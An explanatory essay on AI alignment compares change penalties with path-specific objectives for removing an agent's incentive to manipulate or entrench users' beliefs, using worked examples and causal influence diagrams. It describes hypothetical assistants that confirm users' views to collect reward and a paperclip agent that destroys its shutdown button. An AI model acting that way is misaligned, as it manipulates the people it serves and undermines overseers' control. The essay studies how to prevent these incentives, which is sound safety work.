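# Removing an AI agent's incentive to influence beliefs, compared with penalizing belief change

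## The problem: an assistant that gains when people do not change their minds

Recommender systems, chatbots and other AI assistants choose what a person reads or hears next, which affects what the person comes to believe and want. Developers often train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward is a number that represents how well things are going, such as a count of clicks or a user's rating. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action given what it observes, and training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole interaction. A person's beliefs today affect what she clicks on or praises tomorrow, so an agent can increase its total reward by influencing her beliefs.

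The usual worry is about agents that change people's minds. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximizes long-term engagement then gains by shifting its users towards those preferences. By the same reasoning, if a user already holds a view that is convenient for the agent and would drop it if left alone, the agent gains if she keeps it.

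Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn the preferences of a user, Charlie, once, and then train the chatbot to score well by those preferences over many turns of conversation. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he was about to question them himself. In another example, a robot shares a kitchen with a person who likes delivering plates and has no interest in onions. If she ever put an onion in the pot, she would start to like the work, and her original preferences would be served less well. A robot that maximizes those original preferences therefore has an incentive to block her way to the pot. The paper uses the term "reward lock-in" for cases where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one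 set of preferences.

### Two remedies and a question

One remedy is a change penalty: the designer subtracts from the agent's reward a term that grows with the distance between the person's final beliefs or preferences and some chosen reference. That reference is the baseline. It could be the person's starting state, or an estimate of where she would have ended up under some default action. The idea comes from work on side effects, where the typical problem is a robot that knocks over a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

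task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the task. Krakovna and colleagues want β to be large enough that the robot walks around the vase, which takes only a little extra time, but small enough that a robot told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues apply this kind of penalty to users' preferences. They warn that a recommender that only minimized the distance from a user's initial preferences would be "a system that actively tries to keep the user preferences static". A penalty meant to stop the agent from influencing people would then give it a reason to prevent their preferences from changing.

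The other remedy is the path-specific objective, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They intend it for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. It scores the agent as if its actions had no effect through the person's mind. This does not penalize the agent for changing the belief, but the agent gets no reward through the belief, whichever way it changes. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not intend to affect the belief, which they distinguish from an agent that tries not to influence it and from one that tries to keep it constant.

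If Farquhar and colleagues are right, the path-specific objective avoids the trap that Carroll and colleagues describe. That depends on whether an agent with no incentive to change a belief also has no incentive to keep it from changing. Even if so, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still affect a person's beliefs systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### What counts as a change

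To say that an agent kept a belief from changing, we need some idea of how the belief would have changed otherwise. A natural shift is the change that a person's beliefs or preferences would undergo without the agent's influence. A prevented change is a natural shift that the agent's actions stop from happening.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines influence by comparing two probability distributions over the states a person's mind passes through, one under the agent's policy and one under a policy that always does nothing. If the distributions differ, the agent has influenced the person. By this test, a chatbot that keeps Charlie from changing his mind has influenced him, as has one that talks him into something new. The definition is awkward to apply to a news feed, because a feed has to show some post and so has no clear way of "doing nothing".

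A belief becomes entrenched when it gets harder to revise, whether or not it has moved. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) represents a person's belief about an unknown quantity with two numbers, a mean (her best guess) and a precision (how sure she is of it). If new evidence has precision 1, a person whose belief also has precision 1 moves halfway towards the evidence, while a person whose belief has precision 9 moves a tenth of the way. Both could start with the same best guess, so a survey that measured only the guess would miss the difference.

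In that model, an AI system can raise a person's precision without anyone gaining from it. The system learns her opinion, mixes it with other users' opinions and reports the result back to her. She mistakes the report for independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own opinion, and becomes surer than her evidence warrants.

Narrowing is a fall in the range of beliefs or preferences that a person or population holds. Qiu and colleagues use the loss of diversity across a group as their observable sign of lock-in, which they define as a set of beliefs becoming dominant and staying dominant. But narrowing and entrenchment need not occur together. A population can converge on one opinion because most of its members changed their minds, and it can stay evenly divided while each side becomes harder to persuade.

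### How to read a causal influence diagram

The argument about incentives uses causal influence diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses to work out which things an agent stands to gain by affecting. A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. A square represents the agent's decision, a diamond represents its utility (the quantity it maximizes, here total reward), and round nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into the square shows what the agent can observe when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node may directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop.

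The smallest diagram that raises the problem has one node of each sort. Everitt and colleagues use a system that picks posts for a user and collects her clicks. The posts are the decision, her opinion is the round node and the clicks are the utility. The diagram has three arrows:

- posts → opinion
- opinion → clicks
- posts → clicks

The last arrow is there because some posts attract more clicks than others regardless of what the user thinks. There are thus two paths from the decision to the utility, one direct and one through the user's mind.

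An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when its decision can change its utility by affecting that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Opinion lies on such a chain here, so the incentive is possible, but whether it exists in a given case depends on the numerical relationships the arrows represent.

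The arrow from posts to opinion stands for every way her opinion depends on the posts, including the case where the posts keep her from changing her mind. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on an opinion whether it gains when people change their minds or when they don't.

Everitt and colleagues measure how much posts affect clicks solely by changing the user's opinion. They ask how many clicks the user would give to one set of posts if she held the opinion that a different set would have produced. Since the posts stay the same, any difference in clicks must come from the opinion.

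### An assistant with three choices

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user holds an old view and, left alone, would adopt a new one with probability 0.6. An assistant talks to her once and can take one of three actions. It can act neutrally (N), which leaves the probability at 0.6. It can show her material that confirms the old view (E), which lowers the probability to 0.1. Or it can push the new view (P), which raises the probability to 0.95.

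The assistant receives two rewards. The immediate reward is 1.0 for N and P, and 1.2 for E because this user enjoys agreement. The later reward is 3 if she still holds the old view and 1 if she does not. This might be because the assistant has plenty of material for people with the old view and little for people with the new one. In the diagram, the square is the choice among N, E and P, the round node is the view she ends up with, and the diamond is the sum of the two rewards.

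An agent with neither remedy maximizes that sum. If p is the probability that she changes her mind, the expected later reward is 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or 3 − 2p.

| Action | Immediate reward | Chance of change | Expected later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| E, confirm the old view | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| P, push the new view | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

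The ordinary agent picks E, which beats N by 1.2. The direct part of that lead is 0.2, the difference between the immediate rewards. We can find the rest by mixing the scenarios, as Everitt and colleagues do. We keep the immediate reward of N but give the user the view she would have had after E. The total is then 1.0 + 2.8 = 3.8, which is 1.0 more than N earns. So 1.0 of the lead comes through the user's belief, five times the 0.2 that comes from her enjoyment of agreement.

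That 1.0 depends on how likely she was to change her mind. If her natural chance of changing is q, E earns 2 × (q − 0.1) more than N through her belief. This difference is zero for a user who would hardly have moved anyway (q = 0.1) and almost 1.8 for a user who was about to change her mind (q near 1), so the agent gains most by preventing change in the users who were most likely to change.

If the later rewards are swapped, so that the new view yields 3 and the old one yields 1, the totals become 3.2 for N, 2.4 for E and 3.9 for P, and the agent pushes. The two cases differ only in which of her views earns the agent more reward.

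The example does not specify whether the new view is true or good for her. She might be about to see through a conspiracy theory or about to fall for one. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the agent gains if she keeps her current view. Carroll and colleagues note that their own examples are similar, since telling a different story around the same mathematics can make influence that looked sinister look welcome.

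Suppose an auditor asks users for their view before and after the conversation. Of a hundred users who all start with the old view, on average ninety give the same answer after E, forty after N and five after P. This comparison makes E look like the gentlest of the three actions, and makes the neutral assistant look as if it had unsettled sixty people. A check for narrowing is also misleading. Everyone agreed at the start, and after E two users picked at random disagree 18 percent of the time, so the range of views appears to have widened. Only a comparison with N, where the figure is 48 percent, reveals that there is less disagreement after E than there would have been with a neutral assistant. The example can't be used to measure entrenchment, because it records which view users hold but not how firmly, so the ninety may or may not have become harder to persuade.

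The fault in E is visible only when E is compared with what would have happened under N, where sixty users change their minds instead of ten. At least fifty of the hundred users therefore keep their old view because of what the assistant showed them, and each of them gives the auditor the same answer both times.

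## Formal analysis of change penalties: which ones reward keeping beliefs fixed

A designer who writes a change penalty has to decide what to compare the person with and how to measure the difference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat these as separate choices, along with the weight on the penalty, which the earlier formula called β and they call λ. Work on side effects mostly uses one of three baselines:

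- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its most recent action.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes some version of inaction as the usual baseline. The starting state is a simpler baseline because it doesn't require predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but it is the one that rewards an agent for keeping beliefs fixed.

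### Distance from the starting state

The user in the earlier example starts with the old view, so her expected distance from the starting state is p, the probability that she ends up with the new one. With λ = 2, the penalty subtracts 1.2 from the neutral action N, 0.2 from E (confirming the old view) and 1.9 from P (pushing the new one), leaving totals of 1.6 for N, 3.8 for E and 0.2 for P. The penalty raises E's lead over N from 1.2 to 2.2. A larger λ makes this worse, since the lead is 1.2 + 0.5λ. Under N, sixty users in a hundred would change their minds anyway. The penalty applies to those changes too, and the assistant avoids most of it by choosing E.

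The penalty works little better on the assistant it seems designed for, which earns more when users adopt the new view. Without a penalty, that assistant's totals were 3.2 for N, 2.4 for E and 3.9 for P. P remains the best action until λ reaches about 1.76, and E is best from there on, so N is never the best action. Raising λ until the assistant stops pushing the new view would therefore make it protect the old one.

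Penalizing changes from the starting state can lead to interference, where the agent acts to stop changes it did not cause because its penalty counts them as side effects. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so a robot with this penalty can gain by taking the dish off the belt. Researchers also call such an agent "clingy", meaning that it stops other people from having effects as well as avoiding them itself. A clingy assistant would have a reason to steer a user away from a book or a friend that might change her mind. *Low-impact agency*, a literature review by Naiff and Goel (2023), sets the starting-state baseline aside because of interference.

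### A formal test for interference

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a checkable definition of an interference incentive. It fixes a baseline policy, which represents the default course of action (such as doing nothing), and sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the extra reward or penalty that the designer added to prevent side effects. Let W(π) be the expected discounted sum of that extra reward when the agent follows policy π from the initial state, where discounting means that later rewards count for less. An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy.

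The idea is that an agent should depart from the default only to do its task. If it would depart even without a task, the penalty must be the reason.

In the example, N is the default. Without the task rewards, N scores −0.6λ and E scores −0.1λ under the starting-state penalty. E scores higher for every positive λ, so even a small penalty creates an interference incentive.

Krakovna and colleagues also show that a penalty can fail the test without referring to the starting state at all. Their 2020 method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task is to bring about some state of the world. They consider a world with two states, x₀ and x₁. The default action leads from x₀ to x₁, from which there is no way back, and the other action stays in x₀. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task will require x₀ or x₁, and γ is the discount factor,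 staying put has the higher W whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

With γ = 0.99, this holds unless x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as x₀ to be the future goal. We can read x₀ as a user who still holds her old view and x₁ as one who has permanently changed her mind. Both views are available to her in x₀ but only the new one is in x₁, so an agent that simply values open options gains by stopping her from permanently changing her mind.

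### Distance from the natural shift

The penalty can instead measure distance from what would have happened under N. The user would then have adopted the new view with probability 0.6, so the distance is |p − 0.6|, which is 0 for N, 0.5 for E and 0.35 for P. This penalty applies to changes the assistant prevents as well as changes it causes. N scores higher than E when λ is above 2.4, because 0.5λ then exceeds E's lead of 1.2.

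| Action | Chance of change | No penalty | Starting-state penalty, λ = 2 | Natural-shift penalty, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| E, confirm the old view | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| P, push the new view | 0.95 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

This penalty passes the test for every λ, because N has a penalty of zero and no action can have a lower one. But passing doesn't guarantee neutral behaviour. At λ = 2 the assistant still picks E, by 3.0 to 2.8, because the penalty is too small to outweigh the task rewards, which favour E.

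The complaint that change penalties overlook or even encourage preventing change applies to penalties measured from the starting state, but not to those measured from the natural shift. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their objective with attempts not to influence a state or to keep it constant, and they cite the future-tasks paper as one example. But "keeping it constant" poorly describes that paper's final method, which adds a baseline policy so that the agent will let default changes happen. Carroll and colleagues similarly offered natural preference shifts as an alternative to initial preferences for recommender systems.

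### Longer interactions and offsetting

The example has only one action, so inaction and stepwise inaction give the same baseline. Over many steps the baselines differ, because the agent can undo what it did earlier.

Suppose a tutoring program earns a reward when a student drops a misconception about fractions. She would still have the misconception if the program had done nothing, so her new understanding counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the program is penalized for it at every later step. Once the program has collected its reward, it gains by bringing the misconception back, which is called offsetting. In Krakovna and colleagues' original example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on because the vase breaks in the baseline.

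The stepwise baseline, used in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), removes this incentive. Each comparison starts from the state just before the agent's latest action, so the program is penalized for the lesson once, when it teaches it. By the next day, the student's understanding is part of the baseline.

However, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an assistant talks a user out of subscribing to a newspaper that would have changed her mind a month later. At the next step, her view is the same with or without the subscription. A month later, the baseline also has her without the newspaper, so her unchanged view matches it and the agent is never penalized for preventing the change.

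Inaction rollouts are the standard fix. After each action, the designer simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted sum over all later times. Either method would penalize the assistant for the lost newspaper on the day it gave the advice, if the simulation extends far enough and models her reading correctly.

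Rollouts create a different problem, which the future-tasks paper illustrates with an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated agent does nothing afterwards and so never closes it. Closing the door later does not cancel the penalty. Similarly, an assistant that argues against a user's position to help her practise for a debate would be penalized immediately for the doubts it might leave, and would then have no incentive to explain which of its arguments were bad.

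Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning and preventing harmful offsetting through the task reward. The tutor could earn its reward for each day the student understands fractions, and would then lose reward by reversing the lesson. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of maintaining the outcome. They add that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel suggest running the baseline over a limited window, which would allow the agent to undo recent effects but not old ones. They think reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

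Not all researchers follow the 2020 recommendation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it penalizes each action's effects only once and does not penalize inaction. For beliefs, I would put more weight on the newspaper problem, since people often change their minds long after the conversation that led them to do so.

### When the natural shift is a matter of chance

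Krakovna and colleagues prove that the future-task method with a baseline policy creates no interference incentive, but only for deterministic worlds, where each action has one possible outcome. The method rewards the agent for a future task only once both the agent and an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the baseline state, have reached the goal. If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent can't increase this reward by finishing before the reference agent, so no policy receives more than the baseline policy.

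A designer can't treat people as deterministic, and chance brings back the incentive to interfere. Suppose the assistant is penalized by λ whenever the user's final view differs from that of a simulated user who talked to a neutral assistant, and that chance affects the two users independently. They disagree 48 percent of the time after N, 58 percent after E and 41 percent after P, so pushing the new view (P) now carries a smaller expected penalty than acting neutrally (N). This happens because the simulated user usually ends up with the new view, so the assistant matches her most often by giving every user that view. With the original rewards, the assistant picks E until λ reaches about 11.2 and P above that, and no λ makes it pick N.

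The future-tasks paper illustrates the same difficulty with a person who walks into a room and has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither stop him when he would knock it over nor break it when he wouldn't. Krakovna and colleagues would compare each outcome with a baseline that has the same random events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation, and no one can replay a conversation with the same person and the same random events.

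Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. The distance |p − 0.6| compares probabilities, so it assigns N no penalty. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that put the idea into practice.

### What the distance measures

Even with the right baseline, a penalty misses any change that doesn't affect its distance measure. Suppose a hundred users rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 10. Without the agent, half would end up at 2 and half at 8, for an average of 5. If the agent brings everyone to 5, a penalty on the change in the average is zero, even though the users no longer differ. A penalty based on how far each user ends up from the rating she would have reached without the agent would count 3 points per user.

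Averages can hide prevented change too. For example, sixty of a hundred users with the old view might naturally adopt the new one. If the agent stops thirty of those sixty and converts thirty of the other forty, sixty users still end up with the new view, so the average is the same as it would have been without the agent's influence. Measuring each user separately would catch both kinds of influence, but it requires predicting each person's view, which is harder than predicting the group's average.

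Entrenchment, which need not move a belief at all, calls for another kind of measure. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at which states remain possible. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if getting there takes time or luck. The penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

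The penalty increases for each state that has become harder to reach than it would be in the baseline, and it doesn't decrease for states that have become easier to reach. An agent therefore can't offset closing one option by opening another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with a penalty on lost "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, because an agent could trade one option for another and keep the same empowerment.

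We can apply this to a belief by imagining a user with three possible states: she holds the old view and is open to argument, she holds the old view and is closed to argument, or she holds the new view. She can move from the open state to either of the others, and from the new view back to the open state, but once closed she stays closed. If we ignore how long each move takes, every reachability is 0 or 1.

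If she would naturally have stayed open and the agent leaves her closed, she can no longer reach two of the three states, so the penalty is 2/3. But if the designer describes her only by which view she holds, "open" and "closed" become the same state and the penalty is zero. The description also has to include whatever keeps her belief fixed, such as her confidence or her distrust of other sources.

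Relative reachability penalizes entrenchment heavily but barely penalizes preventing a change that could still happen later. Suppose she would naturally have adopted the new view, and the agent keeps her on the old one but leaves her open to changing her mind. Every state is still reachable, so the penalty is zero, or about 0.003 if each move takes one step and reachability falls by 1 percent per step. The penalty |p − 0.6| has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't depend on how firmly she holds the view she ends up with.

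In Krakovna and colleagues' definition, reachability depends on the best policy available to the agent. Naiff and Goel point out that measures of this kind track what the agent can attain. Applied to beliefs, relative reachability would measure how easily the assistant could bring the user to a view, not how easily she could reach it by herself. A very persuasive assistant could leave her unable to change her mind without its help and incur only a small penalty. The measure would even penalize the assistant for teaching her to resist manipulation, if that made some views harder for it to induce.

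Nobody appears to have applied relative reachability to people's beliefs. The closest work measures people's options in other areas. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) calculates the highest probability of a given recommendation that a user could achieve by changing her own ratings. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems preserve and increase people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure of this ability from Heitzig and Potham, the discounted probability that a person who pursues a goal will reach it. The calculation uses a model of how she actually behaves and doesn't assume that she acts optimally. This would deal with the persuasive assistant, but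 the goals are states of the world, and being able to reconsider an opinion is not obviously a goal that anyone pursues.

### Difficulties that remain with a good baseline

Almost any conversation changes a person's mind slightly, if only because she remembers it. Lindner and colleagues warn that when a system is very sensitive to ordinary actions, a penalty gives the agent an incentive to do nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. A coarser description of the person would help, such as one that records her political views but not her memory of each sentence. But the designer then has to decide which of her beliefs matter.

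A distance measure also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it favors a small amount of toxic waste over a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, an assistant penalized for each belief it changed would favor leaving a user with one new false belief over three new true ones. To correct this, the designer would have to specify which beliefs are better, and much of the reason for using a penalty is that this is difficult to do.

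Choosing λ is hard even in the three-action example. If a user's natural chance of changing her mind is q, the natural-shift penalty makes N beat E only when

λ > 2 + 0.2 / (q − 0.1)

The 2 cancels what the assistant gains through her belief, and the rest cancels the extra 0.2 it earns because she enjoys agreement. The threshold is 2.25 for a user with q = 0.9, but 4 for one with q = 0.2. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the later rewards were 30 and 10 instead of 3 and 1, it would rise from 2.4 to 20.4 for the original user. Lindner and colleagues note that the range of useful λ values can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

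The most serious difficulty for beliefs is that the designer has to predict the natural shift. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 but the designer estimates 0.2. The distances are then 0.4 for N, 0.1 for E and 0.75 for P, so the penalty again favours E, which keeps the user where she is. This happens whenever the estimate is below 0.35, the midpoint between the outcomes of E and N. With an estimate of 0.4, the penalty favours N, but N beats E overall only if λ is above 12. Underestimating how much people would change by themselves therefore has the same effect as using the starting state as the baseline. An estimate based on users whom an earlier system had already entrenched would be too low in this way.

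## Formal analysis of path-specific objectives: why the incentive to hold beliefs fixed disappears

A change penalty leaves the agent's gain from a convenient belief in place and adds a cost meant to outweigh it, while the path-specific objective removes the gain. In the three-action example, confirming the old view (E) earned the assistant 1.0 more than acting neutrally (N) because of its effect on the user's belief, and the penalty worked only if λ was large enough to cancel that amount. If the later reward were the same whatever happened to her belief, E would not have this advantage.

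### From an ignored channel to a general objective

The idea came from the researcher Chris Olah, and Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, helped to formalize it. Suppose an agent's action can affect an outcome C either through a channel B, such as whether people press its shutdown button, or in some other way. Taylor scores an action A′ as if B had responded to another action, A:

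score of A′ given A = E[U(C)], where B follows P(B | do(A)) and C follows P(C | do(A′), do(B))

U is the utility of the outcome, and "do" means we set a variable by intervention instead of observing it. A and A′ can also be random mixtures of actions. A is optimal if no A′ scores higher given A.

Taylor tests this rule on an agent with four options. It can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads people to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, paperclips are worth nothing, and the utility is 10 for shutting down at once and 5 for pressing the button first. An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, the agent takes the state of the button as given, so destroying it gains nothing and means making one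 fewer paperclip.

But no single action is optimal under the rule either, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it assumes about the button. If the agent makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and it should have shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random with equal odds.

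A reply to the post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests fixing the assumption about the channel in advance, using a separate distribution over actions that the agent doesn't optimize. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrow from the action to the channel. One commenter found a loophole in the reply's formula, which conditions on the state of the button. The agent could enter a lottery and arrange for someone to press the button if it lost. The button would then stay unpressed only if the agent won, so the formula would give entering a very high value. Setting the button's state by intervention closes the loophole, because the state then gives no information about the lottery.

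Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to people's opinions. Their redesigned recommender earns reward for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. The posts may still change her opinions, but her new opinions have no effect on the reward. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of posts she has already read. One way to do this is to train it on posts that users saw individually, though that leaves much less data. Continually retraining the model on clicks from users whom the recommender had already influenced would restore the path from posts through opinions to reward.

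Farquhar and colleagues turn these proposals into a general method for agents that act over many steps. In their account, its special cases include the recommender with a model of original opinions, Taylor's rule, and several methods for stopping agents from tampering with their own reward.

### Which states are delicate

In Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a state is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate action can easily change it for the worse.

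They give five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no accepted ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, as with political views. The designers may have a ranking but be unable to describe it. They may be unable to enforce a reward, because the agent can alter the mechanism that delivers it. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading agent profited by deliberately moving an asset's price. Or the designers may want to separate roles, as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law whatever the political consequences.

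An agent can still have an incentive to influence the delicate state when the reward function leaves it out, because that state can affect things the reward depends on, as opinions affect clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. For a news app, Z might be the user's political views, and S might include how often she opens the app and which newspapers she subscribes to. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward.

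### The formal definition of the incentive

Let U be total utility, X a variable such as the user's view, and d some decision the agent could make. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes when it decides. On the left, d affects the outcome only by changing X, and the agent otherwise follows its optimal policy.

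*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, explains the definition with the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Fewer ill students would help, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so there is no control incentive on illness. There is a control incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the test results.

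In the three-action example, the ordinary assistant's best action is E, with a total of 4.0. If we keep its immediate reward of 1.2 but give the user the view she would have had after N, the total is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. These totals differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her view. If we swap the later rewards, so that the new view earns 3 and the old one earns 1, the best action is to push the new view (P), with a total of 3.9. With the view she would have had after N, the total is 1.0 + 2.2 = 3.2. The totals differ again, so the same inequality holds whether the assistant gains by holding her view fixed, as in the first case, or by changing it, as in the second.

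The incentive need not determine what the agent does. Suppose the new view earns more, but agreement is so popular that E earns 3.0 immediately. E then has the highest total, 4.2, although it keeps the user on the view that earns less. The total would be 5.9 if the assistant chose E and the user held the view that follows P, so the assistant has an incentive to change her mind even though its best action leaves her view unchanged.

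### The graphical criterion

Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion looks for a chain of arrows from the decision through X to utility. One half of its proof shows that there is no incentive without such a chain. If the chain is missing, one of two links must be absent:

- The decision has no path to X. X is then the same under every decision, so replacing it with its value under d changes nothing.
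- X has no path to utility. Changing X then leaves utility as it was.

In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal for any numbers that fit the diagram, so a designer can rule out the incentive without knowing how strongly posts affect opinions or opinions affect clicks. The other half of the proof shows that for any diagram with a complete chain, some set of numbers produces the incentive.

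Researchers have used the criterion to analyse other ways of cutting a diagram. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimize each action for its immediate reward and an approval score, but not for later rewards. The paper proves that the agent has a control incentive on the state immediately after its action but on no later state. For a chatbot, this training would remove any incentive to prepare a user's beliefs for later turns, but not the incentive to influence a belief that affects the current reward. It would also remove the incentive to plan through any other part of the world. The path-specific objective cuts the diagram at a particular variable instead of at a point in time, so a tutoring program could still plan a month of lessons.

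### The effect of an action along some paths only

The objective uses a concept from the statistics of cause and effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which in turn changes how well the drug works. To find the drug's own effect, we could fix everyone's aspirin intake at a chosen dose. Pearl instead proposes to give each patient the drug but hold her aspirin intake at whatever it would have been without the drug. He calls the result the natural direct effect:

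E[recovery with the drug, aspirin as without it] − E[recovery without the drug]

Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she would have taken no aspirin. If we fixed her aspirin dose above zero, the drug would appear to work.

Pearl compares this to disabling one causal path, from the drug to headaches, without interfering with the rest of the patient's life. She may still have headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them. Likewise, the path-specific objective lets the agent assume that a user will read, talk to friends and change her mind as she would have done anyway. It does not require the agent to assume that her beliefs stay fixed.

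Everitt and colleagues note that the instrumental control incentive corresponds to the natural indirect effect of the decision through X, in Pearl's distinction between direct and indirect effects. The path-specific objective removes the 1.0 of E's lead over N that comes from the indirect effect and keeps the 0.2 that comes from the direct effect.

Pearl also defines effects along any chosen set of paths. We choose which arrows to keep and name a default action, ā. Along the arrows we keep, the effects of the real action, a, pass as usual. Where we cut an arrow, the node at its end receives the value that the node at its start would have had under ā. Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective as the effect of a on total utility, relative to ā, along the arrows that the designer keeps. They show that ranking actions in this way is the same as ranking them by

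U(a, Z as under ā)

This is the utility of taking action a in a world where the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action.

### How the proof works

In their proof, Farquhar and colleagues first reduce the problem to a single decision, because the graphical criterion applies only to diagrams with one decision. They assume a policy for all of the agent's later actions, so only the current action is left to choose.

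They then cut the arrows from the agent's actions to the delicate state and from the robust state to the delicate state, for the current step and all later ones. The arrows from the robust state matter because the agent can influence a mind indirectly. In the earlier newspaper example, the subscription that the assistant talked the user out of is part of the robust state. If the designer cut only the arrow from the advice to her view, the assistant could still earn reward by influencing her view through the newspaper. With both sets of arrows cut, no chain leads from the current action to her view at any later time, so by the graphical criterion the assistant can have no instrumental control incentive on her view.

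In the cut diagram, the agent's actions can't affect Z, so Z takes the values it would have had under ā, while the rest of the world responds to a as usual. The agent therefore maximizes the formula above. The path-specific effect also subtracts the utility of ā, but this is the same for every action, so it doesn't change their ranking.

The proof leaves a gap because the arrows it removes still exist in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent's incentives depend on the model in which its behaviour is optimal. An agent that does best by the path-specific objective in the real world is the same as one that maximizes ordinary utility in the cut model. It therefore has the incentives of an agent in the cut model, where there is no incentive on Z.

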